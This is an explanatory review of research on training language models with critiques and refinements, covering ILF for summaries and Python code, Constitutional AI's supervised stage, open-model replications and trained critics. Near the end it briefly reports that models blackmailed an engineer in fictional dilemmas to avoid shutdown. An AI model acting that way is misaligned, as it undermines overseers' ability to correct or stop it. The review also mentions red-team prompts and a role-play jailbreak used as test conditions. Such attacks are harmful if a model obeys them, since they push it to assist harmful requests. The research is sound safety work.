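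With only 100 training examples, the improvement disappeared. GPT-3 won 19.6% ± 1.5 of comparisons whether it had trained on drafts or on refined summaries, slightly less than FeedME. In 2022, GPT-3 trained on the same number of refined summaries had been 16 points ahead of FeedME. Stronger reference summaries should lower every model's win rate, but there's no obvious reason they would change the ranking.

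Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the 2023 results differed from those of 2022 partly because the 2023 critiques were more varied and focused less on how to improve the summary. A critique that describes the desired summary is easier to follow than one that only lists faults, so the 2022 refinements may have corrected the summaries more consistently. The researchers also list differences in how they selected refined summaries, who judged the results, which posts they tested on, and which prompts and training settings they used.

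The change in critiques could explain why refined summaries no longer beat drafts, but not why both fine-tuned models fell behind FeedME, because training on drafts doesn't use critiques. The model trained on drafts went from 9 points ahead of FeedME in 2022 to 3 points behind in 2023. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in the training settings or luck in the 2022 result, which came from a test of 100 posts. Whatever the cause, the claim that 100 critiques are enough for human-level summaries did not hold in the larger experiment.

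### Refined summaries against human summaries

The 2023 paper claims that fine-tuning on refined summaries works better than fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Its evidence is a difference of 2.4 points, which is one standard error.

A second evaluation makes the claim look even weaker. Judges ranked the same summaries from the two models again, this time alongside different competitors. The model trained on refined summaries won 36.0% ± 1.8 of comparisons with the human references, and the model trained on human summaries won 35.4% ± 1.8. These increases of 4.7 and 6.5 points are both larger than the difference the claim is based on, and since the summaries hadn't changed, they must come from the judging, which the researchers describe as noisy.

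ILF did better than training on human summaries with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, even though the researchers chose the training settings by testing them on human summaries, which should have favoured the human-summary models. At 1,000 examples, they also mistakenly used a slightly worse setting for the refined summaries. Still, the safest reading is that refined and human summaries worked about equally well as training targets.

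Equal performance would be interesting because it would mean that a model learned as much from the refined summaries as from the human ones, even though the refined summaries were clearly worse. On a separate set of 500 posts, judges preferred the selected refined summaries to the drafts 69.1% ± 1.9 of the time, and preferred the human summaries to the drafts 83.2% ± 1.7 of the time. But a developer who needs short summaries gets little practical benefit, because a critique takes almost as long to write as a summary.

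### Adding comparisons and further rounds

Comparisons improved summaries more than written critiques did and took less time to collect. Scheurer and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train a reward model, which predicted with 73.4% accuracy which of two new summaries people preferred. They then had FeedME write 64 summaries of each test post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-64 sampling). In the second evaluation, these summaries won 45.1% ± 1.9 of comparisons with the human references, 9 points more than ILF. At the speeds recorded for the annotators, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 critiques take about 250. But best-of-64 sampling requires the model to write 64 summaries every time a user wants one.

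The best result came from using both kinds of feedback. When the ILF-trained model, rather than FeedME, wrote the 64 candidates, the win rate rose 5.7 points to 50.8% ± 1.9, about level with the human writers. The researchers infer that critiques and comparisons each provide information the other doesn't. The gain is about two standard errors, so it's probably real, but it may not come from the critiques. GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries did as well as ILF when each wrote a single summary, so it might also have done as well with the reward model choosing among 64, but the evaluation didn't include that combination.

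Except in the repeated rounds, people criticised drafts written by FeedME, although the model being trained was GPT-3. The repeated rounds tested critiques of the trained model's own drafts, so if such critiques are especially valuable, the advantage should have appeared there. But only a fresh copy of GPT-3 trained on pooled data from three rounds clearly beat a model trained once on first-round summaries.

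The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers tuned the training settings of the single-run models for 200 and 300 examples but reused settings chosen for 100 examples for the two-round model. The successful pooled model doesn't quite follow ILF either, since the drafts in its data came from the models trained in stages. The researchers proposed a cleaner test in which the pooled model itself would write the drafts for the next round.

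### Why weaker summaries might make good targets

Scheurer and colleagues attribute the performance of refined summaries to how easy they are to imitate. A language model wrote them, so they should be closer to what GPT-3 already writes than human summaries are. To check, the researchers measured plain GPT-3's loss in nats (natural-log units) on 1,000 training summaries of each kind.

| Target summaries | Preferred to the drafts | GPT-3's loss before training | Win rate after training on 5,000 |
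|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | – | 1.19 | 27.3% |
| Refined summaries | 69.1% | 1.37 | 31.3% |
| Human summaries | 83.2% | 1.61 | 28.9% |

If these are averages per token, as their size implies, GPT-3 typically assigned a probability of about 25% to a token of a refined summary and about 20% to a token of a human summary. So the refined summaries were closer to GPT-3's own output.

Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the drafts were closest of all and training on them produced the weakest of the three fine-tuned models. The best target would have to balance quality against ease of learning, and refined summaries come in the middle on both. This is plausible, but three data points are a weak test of it, especially when the differences in the last column are so uncertain.

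The model trained on refined summaries had a much lower loss on new refined summaries than the model trained on human summaries had on new human summaries. The researchers take this as a sign that the first model learned its targets better. However, 31 people with different habits wrote the human summaries, and such varied text is harder to predict even for a model that has learned all it can from the examples. The researchers also found that nouns, verbs and other content words made up a larger share of GPT-3's loss on refined summaries than on the other two kinds. Training on refined summaries might therefore teach more about what to include and less about phrasing, although the researchers say only that they believe the pattern is related to ILF's good results.

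One measurement is evidence against the closeness explanation. If refined summaries are close to what GPT-3 already writes, training on them should change the model less than training on human summaries does. The researchers estimated the KL divergence between GPT-3 and each fine-tuned model by sampling 2,000 texts of 64 tokens from one model and comparing the probabilities each model assigned to them. In the table, the samples come from the model named first in the brackets.

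| Fine-tuned on | KL(GPT-3, fine-tuned model) | KL(fine-tuned model, GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |
| Refined summaries | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.06 |
| Human summaries | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.01 |

Training on refined summaries changed GPT-3 the most in both directions, which surprised the researchers. They suggest this larger change may partly explain why judges rated ILF's summaries higher.

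The paper's text and table rank these changes differently. According to the text, training on human summaries caused the second-largest change and training on drafts the smallest, but in the table, which is the source of the numbers above, human summaries caused the smallest. Only the text's order matches the order of the win rates, so only that order would fit the suggestion that larger changes bring larger gains. In the table, the model trained on human summaries changed least but still scored above the one trained on drafts. The models also wrote these samples without a Reddit post in the prompt, so the figures measure how their general writing changed and may be a poor guide to how their summaries changed.

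### Python programs

Experiments on code allow a better test of whether closeness matters, because unit tests replace the noisy judges. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 tasks for beginners, each with a description, a correct "gold" program and three unit tests. Chen and colleagues (2024) combine these results with those on summaries.

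The refinement model, a fine-tuned copy of CodeGen-Mono, produced passing programs for 78 tasks. The researchers picked one passing program per task at random and fine-tuned a second copy of CodeGen-Mono on these 78 programs, giving it only the task description as input. They tested this second copy on 100 other tasks.

They report two pass rates. The model writes $n=30$ programs for each task, of which $c$ pass all the tests. The chance that at least one of $k$ programs drawn from the 30 would pass is

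$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. For a task where 3 of the 30 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 72%.

| CodeGen-Mono fine-tuned on | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 59% |
| Gold programs from MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| Programs repaired by people | 33% | 68% |
| Refined programs (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points, from 26% with no fine-tuning to 36%, using only 78 training programs. The 2024 paper's abstract reports a rise from 22% to 36%, but 22% is the score of the model trained on gold programs, which did worse on this measure than the model with no fine-tuning.

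As with summaries, ILF has only a small lead over training on human corrections, 3 points at pass@1 and none at pass@10. The paper reports no standard errors for the pass rates, but an average over 100 tasks can easily be off by a few points, since its standard error can be as high as about 5 points. Comparing models on the same tasks cancels some of that error, but probably not enough to make a 3-point difference convincing.

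The comparison also gives ILF more annotation than the model trained on human repairs. To keep the tasks the same, the researchers trained that model on repairs for only the 78 tasks that the refinement model had solved, although annotators had repaired a program for all 128 tasks, as well as the 44 programs used to train the refinement model. A developer who had paid for this data could have fine-tuned on all 172 human repairs. Chen and colleagues describe ILF as using 122 critiques, 44 to train the refinement model and 78 to produce the final training programs, but this leaves out the 50 critiques that never led to a passing program. The experiment therefore shows that refined programs can be as useful as human repairs, one for one, but not that ILF makes better use of the annotators' time.

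The gap between human repairs and gold programs is more informative. Both are correct, human-written programs for the same 78 tasks, but training on the repairs led to a pass@1 of 33%, compared with 22% for the gold programs. The main difference is that the gold programs were written independently of the model's attempts, while annotators made each repair by copying one of CodeGen-Mono's failed programs and making the fewest edits that would fix it. The researchers discarded any repair that changed the program by more than half the length of the longer version.

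This supports the closeness explanation better than anything in the summary experiments. The researchers checked the explanation by measuring CodeGen-Mono's perplexity on the three kinds of training program. The distributions looked similar overall, but the gold set contained more programs with a perplexity above 100, which means the model assigned them very low probability. Training on those programs may change the model more, which could damage things it already does well.

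The gap may also arise because a repaired program keeps the parts that the model got right and changes only the mistake, which could teach the model more precisely what to do differently. The pass rates can't separate this explanation from closeness. Training on CodeGen-Mono's own passing programs could help, since they are as close to its writing as possible but correct no mistake. Such programs were plentiful, because the model solved 67% of all MBPP tasks at least once in 30 attempts, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

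On either explanation, the benefit comes from a corrected version of the model's own output. Whether a person or a model makes the correction seems to matter much less.

### Replacing the human critics

Chen and colleagues also tried removing people from the process. A newer FeedME model wrote the critiques and repaired the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on the repairs that passed the tests. Pass@1 after training was 19% with one worked example in FeedME's prompt and 25% with two, both below the 26% that CodeGen-Mono scored without fine-tuning. Giving FeedME more tasks, up to 200, improved the results modestly, but they stayed below those of ILF with human critiques.

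The researchers read 50 critiques from each source to find out why. Human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average, and FeedME's addressed 1.1. Human critiques were also longer across the full data, at 69 words against 24. In the sample, 14% of FeedME's critiques identified no bugs and said something like "Great job!", although every program had failed its tests. Another 8% were unrelated to the program. None of the human critiques had either problem.

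FeedME clearly wrote poor critiques, but that may not be why training on its repairs failed. The researchers noticed that its repaired programs were often correct even when its critique was wrong, and the training set excluded incorrect programs. CodeGen-Mono therefore trained on working programs and still didn't improve, much as training on the gold programs hadn't improved its pass@1. If FeedME ignored its bad critiques, it may have written new solutions instead of repairing CodeGen-Mono's attempts, which would have made the programs less like CodeGen-Mono's own. This is speculative, because the perplexity analysis didn't cover FeedME's programs.

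The experiment also changed the critic and the refinement model at the same time. To measure the value of human critiques alone, the researchers would have had to give FeedME's critiques to the same refinement model that received the human ones. They expected the gap between human and model critiques to narrow as models improved. By 2024 they had also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as refinement models, and reported that prompting an existing model is often enough, without training one on human repairs.

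## Constitutional AI's supervised stage: the model criticises and revises itself

Chen and colleagues got poor results when a model replaced their human critics, but Anthropic had already managed without human critics on a different problem, which was how to make a chatbot less harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of written principles, which it called a constitution. People wrote the principles and a few worked examples, but nobody labelled any answer as harmful or harmless.

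The method has a supervised stage, SL-CAI, and a reinforcement-learning stage, RL-CAI. The researchers describe SL-CAI as very similar to Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 method.

### From a harmful answer to a training example

SL-CAI starts with a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF on people's judgements of helpfulness and nothing else. Such a model follows instructions well, including harmful ones, so it writes plenty of drafts that need correcting. The paper's example goes like this:

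1. The model receives a red-team prompt, meaning one designed to provoke a harmful answer. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model writes a draft. It agrees to help and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which doesn't exist.
3. The researchers add a critique request, which asks the model to identify ways in which its last response was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
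4. The model writes a critique: hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
5. The researchers add a revision request, which asks the model to rewrite the response without any such content.
6. The model writes a revision. It now advises strongly against the hack, because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and could get the user into legal trouble.

The revision then replaces the draft as the response to the user's question, and the model criticises and revises it again. After four rounds, the researchers pair each question with its revisions and fine-tune a pretrained model on these pairs.

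In this paper, a principle is a critique request paired with a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round. Many cover harm in general, with small differences in wording. Others are more specific, covering concerns such as gender bias, whether the answer suits young children, and whether a sensitive friend or therapist would say it.

The helpful-only model did all of this from prompts, without special training in criticism. It needed worked examples because it sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, or vice versa.

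Criticising a response in SL-CAI is easier than criticising a summary for ILF, where annotators probably spent most of their time finding the fault. The SL-CAI critic also has much more help than it would with a failed Python program, because the red-team prompts are designed to produce one particular kind of fault and the critique request in the example assumes that the fault is there. Models were also fairly good at recognising harm, picking the more helpful, honest and harmless response with well over 90% accuracy on 221 pairs from earlier work.

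### What enters the training data

| | Red-team prompts | Helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 42,496 | 135,296 |
| Written by a model | 140,335 | 0 |
| Target texts per prompt | 4 revisions | 2 ordinary responses |
| Target texts in total | 731,324 | 270,592 |

The helpfulness data consists of unrevised responses from the helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues mixed it in so that the new model would stay as helpful as possible while it learned from the revisions.

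People could hardly have written critiques at this scale. Writing one for each of the 731,324 revisions would take about 37,000 hours at the speed of the ILF annotators.

The paper contradicts itself on which revisions the model trains on. According to the introduction, the researchers fine-tuned on the final revisions, but the method section says they used the revisions "from all revisional steps". The method section is more likely to be right, because the data description counts four revisions per prompt and the researchers define a series of models, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, in which SL-CAI-n is trained on every revision up to and including the nth. The paper also contradicts itself on the starting point. According to the abstract, the researchers fine-tuned the original model, but the method section specifies a pretrained model, which has had no RLHF.

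For a red-team prompt $c$ with revisions $x_1$ to $x_4$, the loss is therefore

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{4}\log p(x_k\mid c)$$

This is ILF's loss with four targets per prompt instead of one. It doesn't include the critique, the draft or the principle. For the wifi question, the model is trained to produce the advice against hacking from the question alone, without the critique that led to that advice.

In the Constitutional AI paper, the model criticises its answers because it is prompted to, and the fine-tuning covers only the revised answers. Some descriptions of the method obscure this, including Anthropic's earlier public explanation of Claude's constitution, which says that in the first phase "the model is trained to critique and revise its own responses". In a footnote, Bai and colleagues suggest that models could learn to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate AI behaviour,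 which could make human supervision more effective, but they leave the idea to future work.

SL-CAI also has no equivalent of ILF's scoring function. It trains on every revision, good or bad, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to zero in the formula for ILF's weights. The model learns to imitate whatever the critique-and-revise process typically produces.

### More revisions, more principles

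Bai and colleagues tested whether repeated revision helps by scoring the drafts and revisions with preference models, their name for reward models. A model trained on human judgements of harmlessness gave higher scores after each of the four revisions. A model trained on judgements of both harmlessness and helpfulness also gave higher scores, but one trained on helpfulness alone gave lower scores.

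The researchers read the revisions and found that the first usually removed most of the harmful content, while later ones made only minor improvements. They also warned that preference-model scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions fall.

The rise in harmlessness scores could also partly reflect growing evasiveness, because the preference models were trained on older data in which crowd workers had tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". However, the researchers report that the revisions were rarely evasive.

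One of the paper's examples shows how later rounds can change a response. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft recommends small items and busy hours. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique describes this response as "perfect", and the second revision barely changes it. The third critique is that the response should point out that theft is illegal, which it already does, and discourage the user more strongly, so the third revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision removes it.

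The principle drawn in the fourth round seems to be the one about children, which has little to do with a question about shoplifting. If this prompt were in the training data, all four revisions would be targets, including one that stresses the law and one that avoids mentioning it.

Using more principles had no noticeable effect on harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues kept all 16 because they expected a wider range of principles to produce more varied answers. A figure caption says they found that more principles improve diversity, but the main text says they didn't study this quantitatively.

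These scores also measure the revisions, not the models trained on them. A better revision makes a better target, but earlier experiments with summaries showed that the quality of the targets doesn't alone determine how good the trained model will be. Comparing SL-CAI-1 with SL-CAI-4 would show directly whether training on the later revisions produces a better model, but the researchers trained both without reporting that comparison.

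### Why the supervised stage comes first

SL-CAI is only the first stage of the method. In the second stage, the SL-CAI model writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a principle. A preference model learns from these choices and from human judgements of helpfulness. The SL-CAI model is then trained by reinforcement learning against the preference model, as in RLHF.

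Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. Suppose a model agrees to help with the wifi hack 999 times out of 1,000. Two answers from this model would both be harmful about 99.8% of the time, so the preference model would mostly learn which harmful answer is less bad. Reinforcement learning would also rarely have a good refusal to reward. Both problems become much smaller if supervised training first makes refusals common.

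Bai and colleagues say the main purpose of the supervised stage is to change what the model tends to write, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration (trying out unusual answers) and less training overall. They want varied revisions for the same reason, since variety gives the reinforcement learning stage more answers to choose from. They also suspect it helps to start reinforcement learning from the same model that wrote the answer pairs used to train the preference model. The preference model then scores answers similar to those it learned from, at least early on.

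The supervised stage may use such a relaxed procedure for choosing targets because it only has to provide a reasonable starting point. An occasional poor revision would then matter less, because the second stage can correct what the model learned from it.

Crowd workers compared the models by conversing with them and choosing between two models' responses at each turn. The researchers used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to calculate scores with Elo, a rating method from chess. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often workers will prefer one model's responses to the other's.

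| SL-CAI compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | Higher | Higher |
| Helpful-only RLHF | Lower | Higher |
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | Lower | Lower |

SL-CAI clearly improved on its starting point, but it was less harmless than the model trained by RLHF with human labels for harm. This was true even though workers had to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones when both were equally harmless, a rule that the researchers suspect lowered the RLHF model's harmlessness score.

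RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and both RLHF models. But the RL-CAI models started from SL-CAI, while the RLHF models started from the pretrained model. Because the two groups differ in both starting point and source of feedback, the comparison can't separate the effects. Measuring what the supervised stage contributes would require a run with the same AI feedback but without SL-CAI first, and the paper doesn't report one. The claim that the supervised stage shortens reinforcement learning is sensible, but it is supported more by reasoning than by measurement.

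### Small open models

The paper's main results come from a 52-billion-parameter model that outsiders couldn't download. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) repeated the method with Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral answered red-team prompts from Anthropic's public data, then critiqued and revised its answers using Anthropic's published principles. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on revised answers mixed with a large set of ordinary helpful conversations.

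They tested the result on ten red-team prompts outside the training data, and the table shows how many each model handled safely. The jailbreak in the table is a prompt that tells the model to play a character with no restrictions. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the revision was the better answer and the draft the worse one.

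| Test condition | Baseline | Fine-tuned on revisions | Fine-tuned on revisions, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| With a safety instruction | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| With the jailbreak | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| With both | 1 | 7 | 7 |

All of the improvement came from the supervised stage. DPO couldn't have raised the score in the first two conditions, because the supervised model already had a perfect score, but it also added nothing with the jailbreak, where there was room to improve. In Anthropic's experience, the second stage helped a lot. But ten prompts are too few to establish a general difference, and DPO on this data isn't the same as Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

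Adding 15% of the revised data didn't make the model less helpful. Its score on MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, rose from about 6.25 to about 6.38. The researchers suggest the score rose because the instruction-tuned Mistral model that wrote the revisions was fairly good, so a model that imitated its text picked up some of its general helpfulness. Similarly, GPT-3 got better at summarising when it was trained on FeedME's uncorrected drafts. The safety gain is harder to explain this way, since many of Mistral's uncorrected answers to red-team prompts were harmful.

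Some revisions began with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which a model would learn to repeat to users, so Hugging Face wrote new worked examples to discourage them. Some critiques also missed obvious violations of the principles.

A second replication, Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), went worse. It used Llama 3-8B, about the same size as Mistral 7B. Zhang trained the model to follow instructions, had it revise its answers to red-team prompts, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 revised examples. Zhang then applied DPO to 5,000 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4o.

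| | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first question | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became much safer but less helpful, and most of the loss was on follow-up questions. The final model also showed signs of collapse. It would get stuck in a loop at the end of an answer, repeatedly thanking the user, wishing them a great day, and inviting further questions.

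Zhang traced the loops to the training targets. Many of the final revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and the fine-tuned model seems to have learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences. A critique about harm won't cover this fault, but a filter could easily catch it. SL-CAI has no such filter, so the model was trained on the repeated emojis.

The paper concludes that the ability to self-improve appears only in larger models. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, because the slightly smaller Mistral model went through the same procedure without any reported collapse. The two projects also differed in ways that could matter. Hugging Face used a better instruction-tuned model to write the revisions and, like Anthropic, mixed in many helpful conversations, while Zhang's description of the supervised stage mentions only revised answers.

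In a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to clean the revisions before fine-tuning and the answer pairs before DPO. The cleaning removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings without changing whether an answer refused or complied. Training then ran smoothly, with the supervised loss falling from 2.06 to 1.73 and the model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones rising from 32% to 68%.

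The report presents this as evidence that cleaning prevents collapse, but it gives no test results for harmlessness, helpfulness or repetition. A smooth training run can't replace those tests, because repeated emojis are part of the target and a model that learns to copy them also lowers its loss. Cleaning the revisions is probably still a good idea, since it removes a known fault before the model can learn it.

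### Training a separate critic

If a model critiques its own work poorly, a developer can use a different critic. *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions* (2024) used conversations that open models held with themselves. It reports that these models, including Mistral Large and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, couldn't write stable critiques of the conversations, so GPT-4 wrote the critiques and the open models did the rewriting.

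In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a critic on written feedback. Human annotators and commercial models described the strengths and weaknesses of models' responses to tasks involving text, images, audio and video, and suggested improvements. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce this feedback when given the task and the response.

This is the loss $-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)$, but here it doesn't have to rely on transfer. Ji and colleagues only need the trained model to criticise, because the original model still does the rewriting.

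They tested whether the separate critic was necessary by having the original model rewrite its responses using critiques from either itself or the trained critic. GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared each rewritten response with the original. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the rewritten response won.

| Task | Model criticises itself | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image to text | 44.8 | 57.8 |
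| Text and audio to text | 47.5 | 64.5 |
| Text and video to text | 39.6 | 63.8 |
| Text to image | 33.4 | 56.9 |
| Text and image to text and image | 41.8 | 67.2 |

When the models criticised themselves, their revised responses lost to the originals more often than they beat them on every task. SL-CAI with these models on these tasks would therefore train on responses that were, on average, worse than the originals. When the same models used feedback from the trained critic, their revisions were better than the originals on every task.

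The results don't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's model was larger, and it had to recognise harm in answers to prompts designed to elicit it. The models in *Align Anything* mostly had around 7 billion parameters and had to find faults of many kinds, including in images and video. The trained critic's advantage comes from more than practice at criticism. Its training data included feedback from people and stronger models, so it may have learned things about good responses that the original model hadn't.

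Ji and colleagues pair each rewritten response with its draft and train on the pairs with DPO or reinforcement learning, instead of using the rewritten responses as targets for supervised fine-tuning. This gave better scores than training on ordinary human preferences in all 18 comparisons they report. For example, DPO with ordinary preferences lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions about images from 90.0 to 88.2, while DPO on the new pairs raised it to 97.4.

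The paper summarises these gains as an average improvement 5.83 times that of the baseline, which is misleading because a ratio of gains becomes huge when the baseline barely improves. On questions about video, DPO on the new pairs raised the score from 3.01 to 3.29, while ordinary DPO raised it to 3.03. The first gain is 14 times the second, but the final scores differ by only 0.26 points.

### Critique-and-revise data in 2025 and 2026

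It is unclear how much current commercial models depend on this kind of data. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and said its approach had "evolved significantly" since it began using Constitutional AI on Claude in 2023. According to the announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data: material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses.

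Those responses could come from critique and revision, but the announcement doesn't mention either step. Fortune (2026), reporting on the new constitution, wrote that Claude uses its principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. That matches the 2022 paper, so it may describe the original method rather than current practice. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published whether its recent models still train on critique-and-revise data, or how much they use.

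The recipe is easier to find in research and public software. NVIDIA's documentation includes a script that generates SL-CAI data with Mistral 7B. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) also fine-tunes a Mistral model on prompts and revised answers. Its critic must return a reason and a list of required changes. Its reviser must use only that critique and avoid referring to the original answer. This keeps the revision closer to the critique than Anthropic's requests did, but the training data still doesn't include the critique.

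*Reflect* (2026) describes a system that checks and revises a model's responses under written principles while the model is in use, producing revised answers as a by-product. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 of the results. They included an instruction describing the principles in half of the training prompts, so that the model would also work well when the same system revised its answers later.

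Recent research from Anthropic suggests that good answers may not be enough as targets. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up on findings from the previous year that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports in a summary that training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour was often insufficient. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked better, as did training on richer descriptions of its character. The most effective strategy seemed to be teaching the principles and demonstrating the behaviour together. Claude's explanations are a kind of evaluative text that SL-CAI leaves out of its targets, although they aren't critiques of Claude's own drafts.

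## Whether the critique improves the refined output

ILF and SL-CAI train on the refined output alone, so a critique can help the trained model only by leading to a better refined output. To test whether it does, Scheurer and colleagues had models improve draft summaries without a critique and compared the results with refinements that used one. Bai and colleagues ran the same test on answers to red-team prompts. In both cases, models made a good part of the improvement without a critique.

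### What a critique can add

A critique might improve a rewrite for three different reasons:

- **New information.** The critique may contain something the refinement model doesn't know and couldn't work out from the task and the draft.
- **A pointer to the error.** The model may be able to fix a fault but not have noticed it.
- **More computation.** A model that writes a critique before rewriting does extra work first, because it computes something for every token and can build on what it has already written.

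The critique "It leaves out that she has already moved out" mainly directs the model to something it can already read in the post. It would give the model new information if it added that readers of this forum care most about whether a couple still live together.

The kind of critic a developer needs depends on why refinement improves the output. If extra computation is enough, the model can critique its own output and nobody has to pay annotators. If the model needs to be shown the faults in its output, the critic has to find them but doesn't have to know how to fix them. If the model needs new information, the critic must be able to supply it.

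Comparing a person's critique with no critique tests the first two reasons together, because the model writes nothing extra before it rewrites. Comparing a model's own critique with no critique excludes outside information, but it doesn't separate the effect of pointing out the fault from the effect of extra computation. Replacing the critique with text of similar length that doesn't describe the draft's fault would separate them. Chen and colleagues came close to this by giving CodeGen-Mono critiques written for other programs. Its success rate fell, but the mismatched critiques could also have misled the model.

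### Human critiques of summaries

In the 2023 experiments, FeedME rewrote its draft summaries of 500 posts with and without the annotators' critiques. Judges compared the rewrites with the drafts, and crowd workers checked whether each summary addressed the critique's most important point.

| Summary | Win rate against the draft | Fixes the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without a critique | 59.4% ± 2.1 | 30.8% ± 2.1 |
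| Rewritten with a critique, random choice from five | 63.9% ± 2.0 | 49.6% ± 2.2 |
| Rewritten with a critique, model's choice from five | 69.1% ± 1.9 | 57.4% ± 2.2 |
| Written by an annotator | 83.2% ± 1.7 | 74.0% ± 1.9 |

An unchanged draft would score 50%, so telling the model to improve the summary, without a critique, accounts for about half the total gain from rewriting and selection. The critique adds 4.5 points, about 1.6 standard errors if the two win rates are independent. Its effect on what the model fixed is much clearer, at 19 points, or about six standard errors.

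The 4.5-point rise in win rate is fairly large given that the critique led to a fix in only 19 more summaries out of every 100. If those summaries would otherwise have won 59.4% of their comparisons, winning all of them would raise the overall win rate by only about 7.6 points. On this estimate, the critiques were useful when FeedME followed them, but FeedME missed their main point half the time. Newer models follow critiques better and might gain more, though they might also find more of the faults unaided.

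Scheurer and colleagues note that the human summaries addressed the main point of the feedback 74.0% of the time, although the writers didn't explicitly receive it. The same annotator wrote both the critique and the ideal summary for a given post, which makes this less surprising. The figure is more useful as a rough ceiling, because either people leave a fault in about a quarter of their own summaries just after naming it, or crowd workers often fail to recognise the fix. FeedME's 57.4% looks better against that ceiling than against 100%.

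The researchers also conclude that feedback is especially important when a model selects the best of several rewrites. But they didn't test selection on summaries rewritten without a critique, where it might also have added the 5.2 points. That seems quite possible, since choosing the longest summary had worked better than asking a model which one followed the critique.

The main experiments didn't include a model trained on summaries rewritten without critiques. Training GPT-3 on refined summaries instead of drafts raised its win rate against human summaries by 4.0 points. Some of that small gain presumably came from the instruction to improve the draft, so the critiques themselves may have contributed even less.

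The 2022 experiment found a larger difference. Of the selected summaries rewritten with a critique, 72.0% ± 4.5 incorporated at least one of its points, compared with 15.0% ± 3.6 of summaries rewritten without it. The selected summaries beat the drafts 67.0% ± 3.1 of the time. But each was chosen from 20 candidates for being the most similar to the critique, which favours summaries that repeat its content. The 72.0% therefore reflects both the critique and the selection. The 2023 comparison between 30.8% and 49.6% is a better estimate of the critique's own effect.

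*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) compared written critiques with votes, a cheaper kind of human feedback. In the experiment, 411 finance professionals wrote 3,853 critiques of business briefs generated by language models and voted for the best of three responses to each query. One refinement method used the critiques. The other gave a model only the votes and had it infer what the professionals liked and disliked.

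Another 100 professionals judged the results without knowing how they had been produced. Both methods significantly improved on the experts' favourite responses, mostly where the original was weak, and the judges rated the two similarly overall. In 2022, refinement had also helped summaries more when the draft was worse. The written critiques led to improvements that drew more on knowledge of finance, while the votes worked better for finding and removing irrelevant material. One would expect this if the critiques contained new information and the model could already recognise padding. But both methods used expert judgements, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the model could have improved the briefs without them.

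### Critiques that the model writes itself

In SL-CAI the model critiques its own responses, so the critiques can't add outside information. To test whether the critiques helped, Bai and colleagues also asked the model to revise its responses without critiquing them first. They scored both kinds of revision with the same preference model, trained on judgements of harmlessness.

Revisions that followed a critique generally scored higher for small models, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large ones. The figure's caption nevertheless describes the scores with critiques as "always slightly better". The paper's list of contributions includes the improvement in harmlessness from critiques but not how little they helped the large models.

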